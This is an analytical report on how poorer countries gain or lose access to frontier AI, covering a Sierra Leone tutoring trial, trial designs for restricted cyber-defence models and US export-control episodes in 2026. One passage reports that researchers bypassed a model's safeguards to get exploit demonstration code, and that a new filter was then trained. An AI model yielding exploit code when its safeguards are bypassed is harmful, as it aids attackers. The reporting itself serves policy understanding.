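The World Bank estimated that AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2% of jobs in developing economies (EconoTimes, *World Bank Says Local Readiness Will Shape AI Gains in Developing Economies*, 2026). Jobs in high-income countries were more than three times as likely to be exposed to automation by AI (Roy, *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality*, 2026). The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity, connectivity, data, skills, management and institutions as the main constraints on adoption. An AI developer can lower prices and improve language support, but most of these constraints are beyond its control.

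### A trial in Sierra Leone

When a poor country gets both access and support, the benefits can be large. In Sierra Leone, Google and the education group Fab AI tested Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini chatbot that coaches students through problems without simply giving them the answers. *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team, Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,763 junior secondary students in 48 mathematics classes. Half of the classes used Gemini, according to the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economic experiments. Teachers used it in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks, and were asked to use it for 12 hours in total.

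Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more in the Gemini classes than in the other classes. That would move an average student from the middle of a class of 100 to about 40th place. Google DeepMind (2026) equated the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical learning progress. The comparison included every student in the Gemini classes, however little they used the tool, so keen students choosing to use it more can't explain the result.

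Google's *Empowering African students and teachers with AI* reported a larger figure, 0.38 standard deviations, for students who reached 12 hours of use. The average student in the trial used the tool for 15 hours. The larger figure is a less reliable guide for a government planning a national programme, because some students will miss lessons or use the tool less than intended.

Google and Fab AI registered their plan in advance and used externally validated tests, but Google had an interest in a good result. Eight weeks is also too short to show whether the students kept what they learned.

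The trial is strong evidence that a low-income country can benefit from an ordinary model now. It is much weaker evidence about which obstacle had held the students back, because the Gemini classes got the tool, time in the timetable and teachers with a plan for using it, while the other classes got none of these. Google DeepMind has released a guide to the teaching methods, which suggests it considers teachers important to the result. A further trial could give some classes the chatbot alone and others the chatbot with trained teachers. If only the classes with trained teachers improved, money spent on training would do more for learning than a cheaper subscription.

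### Why usage data can't settle the question for restricted models

Poorer countries could gain substantially from restricted models even if few of their people use chatbots. Usage data describe whole populations, whereas access to Mythos matters mainly to a few hundred specialists in each country. A national response team may have reliable electricity, fast internet and trained staff even if most people in the country have none of these. India's response team practised with weaker models while it waited for Mythos, which suggests that lack of permission was what held that team back.

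Usage records for a restricted model don't help either. An excluded country's use of Mythos is zero whether its defenders would have used the model well or not used it at all. Records from approved organisations would also be misleading, because developers chose those organisations partly for their skill and security, so they would probably do better with the model than the average applicant.

A randomised trial could measure the effect of each obstacle separately. Suppose a developer finds 150 banks, utilities, hospital groups and response teams in poorer countries that pass its security checks, and randomly divides them into five groups of 30. Each group gets different help for six months. Reviewers then count the serious flaws each organisation has repaired on its own systems, without knowing which group it is in.

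The table shows two sets of invented results, giving the average number of repairs per organisation.

| What the group gets | If permission is the main obstacle | If skills are the main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A public model at full price | 10 | 10 |
| The restricted model at full price | 25 | 11 |
| The restricted model and free credits | 26 | 12 |
| The restricted model, free credits and a visiting engineer | 30 | 30 |
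| A public model, free credits and a visiting engineer | 13 | 28 |

If permission is the main obstacle, repairs will rise sharply as soon as an organisation gets the restricted model. If skills are the main obstacle, nearly all of the increase will come from having the engineer, and organisations will complete almost as many repairs with a public model as with the restricted one. If price is the main obstacle, repairs will rise mainly when the developer adds free credits to the restricted model.

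Such a trial would need to start soon after a model's release, since the lead over open models may last only five to seven months. It need not delay anyone's access, because Anthropic has admitted organisations to Project Glasswing in stages and could choose the order by lottery when more applicants qualify than it can take at once. Each extra participant would add some risk of theft or misuse, so even the groups with a public model should pass the same checks before the draw. Developers would still learn little from the results about organisations that can't pass those checks, which may need the most help.

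Researchers could use the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November 2026 to test sooner whether lack of permission was holding defenders back. Until then, many defenders had no permission to use a model that could hack as well as Mythos 5, but afterwards they could download one. If permission had been the obstacle, their repairs should have sped up more than those of organisations that already had Mythos.

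For example, suppose banks with Mythos went from 20 repairs a month to 22, while banks without it went from 10 to 18. The increase of two at banks with Mythos roughly measures the effect of everything else that changed in November, such as greater fear of attack now that criminals had the model too. Subtracting it from the increase of eight at banks without Mythos leaves six extra repairs a month that the open model may explain. If banks without Mythos had shown no extra increase, permission might not have been their problem, or they might have lacked the servers and engineers to run such a large model.

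Anthropic and OpenAI know which organisations they approved, refused or never heard from, but the organisations hold the records of when they fixed their weaknesses. A central bank that supervises banks with and without access to the models could collect those dates without publishing any bank's weaknesses.

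## When a government decides which countries may use a model

Some defenders need a government's permission as well as a developer's. In July 2026, India was still negotiating with both Anthropic and the US authorities for access to Mythos. American decisions matter most because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are American companies and must obey US export law.

### Authority and leverage

A government can bind every developer on its territory, including one that would rather sell a dangerous model than restrict it. It also has secret intelligence about who might misuse the model, and voters can remove a democratic government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) accepts part of this case, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it follows a fair and transparent process set out in law. *The Trump Administration Has Created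 a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, criticizes the administration but agrees that the executive may sometimes need to act against a model that threatens national security.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. If the comparison holds, letting a company choose its own foreign customers looks reckless. Unlike a nuclear weapon, though, a model that finds software flaws can help the country that uses it to fix them.

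The case against government control is that governments put their own citizens first and may use access as a bargaining chip. Leicht pointed out that the Trump administration tends to use leverage in one area to win concessions in another, for example by threatening to withhold intelligence to break a deadlock over trade. Intelligence agencies also have a conflict of interest, because they use unpatched software flaws to spy on other countries. Leicht thought the US National Security Agency (NSA) would like to know which flaws a new model could find, so it could exploit them before everyone installed the patches. Anthropic's engineers reportedly already help the NSA use Mythos against adversaries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

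A government gains little when a bank in Ghana buys access to a model, and it would take much of the blame if someone there misused it. A government that decides alone will therefore probably refuse too often. Companies are self-interested too, but they have a reason to let foreign customers in because they earn money from them. Outsiders may also find a government's refusals hard to challenge, because officials can keep their reasons secret. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* described these decisions as quietly moving from open politics to national security.

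### The AI Diffusion framework

The US government first tried to set every country's level of access to AI on 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Commerce Department's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion covered exports of advanced chips and model weights. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) describes the three groups into which the framework divided countries.

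| Group | Members | Advanced chips | Weights of the most powerful closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies, such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom | Almost no limits | Generally no limits |
| 2 | Most of the world, including Kenya, India, Israel and Singapore | Limited amounts | Only companies based in Group 1 could keep them there, in secure data centres |
| 3 | Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Afghanistan and South Sudan | Almost none | None |

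A company belonged to the same country group as its ultimate parent's headquarters, so a Chinese firm could not move to a less restricted group by opening an office in Japan.

The rule on weights applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, which would take 20,000 chips about two months if each performed 10^15 operations a second. The department used this figure as a rough proxy for ability. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The control would therefore have stopped applying to a closed model once a more powerful open model was available.

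All 18 allies were high-income countries, but so were some members of Group 2. The limits on chips would have mattered most to countries that wanted to build large data centres. Most countries in Group 2 could have imported about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips over three years, far more than Malawi was likely to buy. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had much bigger plans, and the framework was partly a response to them, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The restrictions on Group 3 would have been harsher on poor countries such as Somalia and the Central African Republic, where universities would have faced the same ban as the armed forces.

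The Trump administration abandoned the framework in May 2025, just as its main requirements were due to take effect. The Commerce Department called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". Seven Republican senators had warned that it would push other countries towards cheap Chinese alternatives. Because companies never had to comply with most of it, nobody can measure how it would have affected poorer countries.

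### Exporting weights and selling access

A company that exports a model's weights permanently loses control of them, whereas one that sells access over the internet can still watch for misuse and close accounts. A rule on exporting weights therefore targets the greater danger. However, Just Security, an American journal on law and security, pointed out that a foreign adversary can get useful answers from a hosted model without having its weights. A rule on the use of hosted models is much harder to apply, because the company has to know who every customer is.

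Whether a government restricts where a model is stored or who may use it also matters to poorer countries. Under the Diffusion framework, a hospital in Ghana could have kept using a hosted chatbot. A Ghanaian company could not have stored the most powerful closed models in its own data centre, but few companies there could have tried. A restriction on use can cut off anyone with an account.

The US Commerce Department issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to let the department regulate remote use, but in June 2026 the department acted as though it already had that power.

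### The June 2026 directive

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for vetted partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials |
| 26 June | The department let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
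| 30 June | The department withdrew the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned worldwide |

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm on a Friday. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the company needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, wherever that person was. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report published in News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States, because US export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export.

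Anthropic could usually estimate where a request came from, but it could not infer the user's nationality from that location. A Canadian engineer in Texas would look the same as an American colleague at the next desk. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Its older models stayed available.

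The shutdown stopped some of the US government's own work. The NSA had been using the latest Mythos model and was among the users affected, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that allowed a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the controls remained for all other organisations. The South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) cited a Reuters source who said the list had more than 100 companies and institutions, many of them among the 500 largest US companies. The administration did not reveal how it had chosen the approved organisations (Fatimah, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, 2026).

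Four days later, Lutnick announced that nobody needed a licence for either model any longer. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. Sobhan reported that the department could restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

Foreign defenders did not regain access to Mythos 5 that day, even though the legal barrier was gone. Anthropic had restored access only for the approved American organisations and was still discussing its foreign partners with the government. Two weeks later, Indian officials cited US export restrictions as an obstacle, although the formal controls had ended. Informal coordination between a company and its government can evidently exclude a country for longer than a published rule does.

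### The safety concern

Lutnick's first letter did not explain why the controls were necessary. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

Anthropic thought this was a minor problem. In its tests, weaker models could identify the same flaws, and every model tested could also write the demonstration code. One of the weaker models, Kimi K2.7, already had public weights. If those tests were sound, the Amazon technique gave attackers nothing new. But officials could reasonably have worried that someone who had found one way past the safeguards would find a more dangerous one.

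Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which inconvenienced programmers in every country. Anthropic reported that the Commerce Department's own AI testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the testers already thought that about the old safeguards on 12 June, it is hard to see why a worldwide ban was the right first step. But this account is Anthropic's, and the government has not published its assessment.

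Critics attributed the order to the administration's dispute with Anthropic. The company was fighting the Defense Department in court over its designation as a "supply-chain risk", which it called retaliation for refusing to relax limits on military use. The Center for American Progress thought this history gave people little reason to trust the administration. But the order disrupted the NSA too, and within two weeks the government had asked OpenAI, which had no such dispute, to limit a release. Both facts fit a real security concern better than a grudge, though officials may have had more than one motive.

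### A private letter as law

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department doesn't have to publish a rule or invite comments first.

The letter cited two legal powers. One lets the department set temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an export might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. Mayer Brown thought the worry about foreign intelligence had some factual basis, but it knew of no precedent for using that power to require a licence for exports to every foreigner in the world.

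Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic, had used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It sued the government, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. The government withdrew the controls before the end of the month, so the court probably had no order left to strike down. If so, the next company to get such a letter will face the same legal uncertainty.

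Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, defended the order before a congressional committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said other departments had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licences. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was increasingly making policy through private letters to single companies.

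Foreign users could have read a published rule and prepared for it, but they would still have had no vote on it. The Center for American Progress wanted Congress to let the executive restrict a model only temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. That would protect American companies from arbitrary orders, but a ministry in Kenya would depend on one of those companies to sue on its behalf.

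### GPT-5.6 and the executive order

On 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme. A developer could show the government a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the director of the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to count. Chatham House reported that lobbying had reduced the period from the 90 days in an earlier draft.

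The order stated that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Its practical effect became clearer on 26 June. OpenAI had planned to open its GPT-5.6 models to everyone that day, but at the government's request it released them only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

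The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, so the public waited 12 days. OpenAI had agreed to the limit, but the government had just shut down a competitor's models. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary route. A developer that knows this can't refuse as freely as the word "voluntary" implies, which is why the Center for American Progress called the system licensing in all but name. In mid-July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) likewise described power over access moving from the companies to the administration.

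A 12-day delay does little harm to a school or a shop. The harm to a defender depends on whether attackers get the model on the same day as everyone else. If they do, a bank in Peru that waits 12 days is no worse off against criminals than before, though it is worse off than the American firms that used those days to search their systems.

### The rules since August

The administration finished the voluntary scheme by its 1 August deadline but did not disclose its contents (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It had still not published them on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that, a month later, outsiders did not know which models the scheme covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the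 Center for American Progress article, so the two criticisms are not independent, but it is easy to confirm that the text is unpublished.

In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, and it initially offered that model only to US organisations.

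This is differential access applied to countries, with the United States getting access first. It disadvantages countries that get access later and have no testing body of their own. If the British institute gets a model late, its published warnings may reach them late too.

The administration dropped its request in October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). That month, the president's AI task force also said developers must report security incidents involving their models.

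As of December 2026, a defender outside the United States doesn't need a US export licence under the June letter to use Mythos or Fable. Anthropic's verification programme accepts applications from abroad, though the US government helps review those for its highest tier. The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls by letter, and a foreign applicant can't check whether the unpublished scheme affects its chances.

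### Developers' own country lists

Developers were excluding countries before the US government intervened. Anthropic and OpenAI each list the countries where they offer their services, and neither list includes China. A ban by location is easy to get around, because a Chinese company can open an office in Singapore and buy access there. Anthropic's ownership rule, which bars firms with majority owners in excluded regions, is meant to prevent this.

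Suppose a Chinese telecoms group owns 60% of a mobile operator in Zambia. The operator couldn't use Claude to protect its network, even if all its staff and customers were Zambian. If the group sold 15% to a local pension fund, its share would fall to 45% and the operator would pass the ownership test. Its customers would face the same danger from hackers in both cases. The rule may therefore restrict access more in countries where Chinese firms have built and own much of the infrastructure, and many of those countries are poor.

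Anthropic's worry about Chinese government pressure extends to majority-owned subsidiaries of Chinese companies because the parent company can usually direct them. A more precise rule would allow a subsidiary to use the model through an independent security firm, which would see the requests and return only the repairs.

Country lists don't keep out everyone they are aimed at. In July, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. He said the company had used Nvidia servers in Thailand and a platform that hid its activity, according to the International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group. If Kratsios was right, a well-funded developer was able to copy the model while ordinary Chinese users still couldn't use it.

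### Nationality, alliances and income

The June order restricted access by nationality, regardless of a country's wealth. Canada had received access to Mythos earlier that month, and Anthropic had offered it to the European Union after weeks of negotiation. Both lost it on 12 June. Every American company also lost access for the next two weeks.

The second letter ended that equality by restoring access to selected US organisations. A Malawian engineer who worked for one of them could use Mythos 5 again, while an equally skilled engineer at Malawi's national response team could not. A large German bank could not use it either.

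Poor countries lost less access to Mythos than rich ones, because most of them probably never had any. No low-income country was known to have joined Project Glasswing. They did lose Fable 5, but it had been on sale for only three days, so few hospitals or start-ups could have come to depend on it. Anthropic's older models also still worked. The same order would do far more damage if it covered a model that thousands of clinics had used for a year.

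Wealth mattered more when countries tried to regain access. Leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for advanced AI at their June summit. Chatham House expected the scheme to increase fears of a gap between countries with access and those without. The UK had an institute whose testing American developers wanted, and the EU had a large market. Malawi has neither, and nobody has publicly proposed a trusted-partner scheme for low-income countries.

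The record so far only partly supports the fear that the US will use access as leverage. The US government repeatedly gave American organisations priority, but no public report appears to show it demanding a trade concession or another unrelated favour in return for access. It showed that it could make such a demand when it cut off the world's access within an evening. Other governments have to plan for that possibility, whatever the administration intended in June.

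The next order might also be easier to sustain. In June, American customers lost access along with foreigners, so they had strong reason to press for a quick solution. If developers learn to verify nationality, they could obey such an order by cutting off only foreigners, and American companies would have much less reason to object.

### What other countries can do

Some politicians and business leaders want their countries to build their own models. European lawmakers called America's power to shut off access a "kill switch" and cited it as a reason for AI sovereignty. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the June order a "massive wake-up call" (Rieger, 2026, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*). Cohere would benefit if governments stopped relying on American developers, but the danger of losing access is still real.

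Few poor countries could afford to train a frontier model. Suppose a government rents chips at $2 an hour each and gets 40% of their full speed of 10^15 operations a second. A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million, excluding staff, data and failed attempts. That is roughly 1% of Malawi's annual national income. The US government set 10^26 operations as a threshold in January 2025, so a model trained at that scale might be well behind the current frontier. Twenty countries could share the cost at about $7 million each and get a model that handled their languages well. But they would need to train a new one regularly, and their model would be unlikely to match Mythos at finding flaws.

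Leicht doubted that even middle powers could build their own frontier systems today, and preferred that they offer American companies cheap power for data centres in return for guaranteed access. To protect their investment, the companies would lobby hard against any US government order to break such a deal.

This suits Norway or the United Arab Emirates better than Malawi. A 100-megawatt data centre uses about 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, so a discount of three cents per kilowatt-hour would cost the host about $26 million. A government would struggle to defend that expense where most people have no electricity at home. Developers would also want strong protection against theft of model weights, and Leicht noted that many countries had not begun to think about securing their data centres. A few poorer countries with large hydroelectric dams, such as Ethiopia, might have something to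 offer, especially if they negotiated together with their neighbours.

Even a signed guarantee might not have preserved access in June. Keeping it would have meant breaking US law and risking criminal penalties, so Anthropic would almost certainly have broken its contract with the host country. The host could then have turned off the power, but that would have hurt Anthropic without restoring access to the model. A guarantee is more useful if it also obliges the company to pay compensation or help customers move to another model.

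Preparing a backup costs much less. A national response team can keep a downloaded copy of an open-weight model and design its tools to work with more than one supplier. If the model needs 32 rented chips at $2 an hour each, a full day of practice costs about $1,500, and four such days a year cost about $6,100. After a cut-off, the team would have weaker tools but could keep working.

The backup also carries a political risk, because the strongest open models are Chinese. After Kratsios accused Moonshot, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions against companies whose copying amounted to theft. Sanctions could lead American cloud companies to stop hosting a sanctioned company's models. The response team would still have the copy on its own disks, but it might have to run it on servers in another country.
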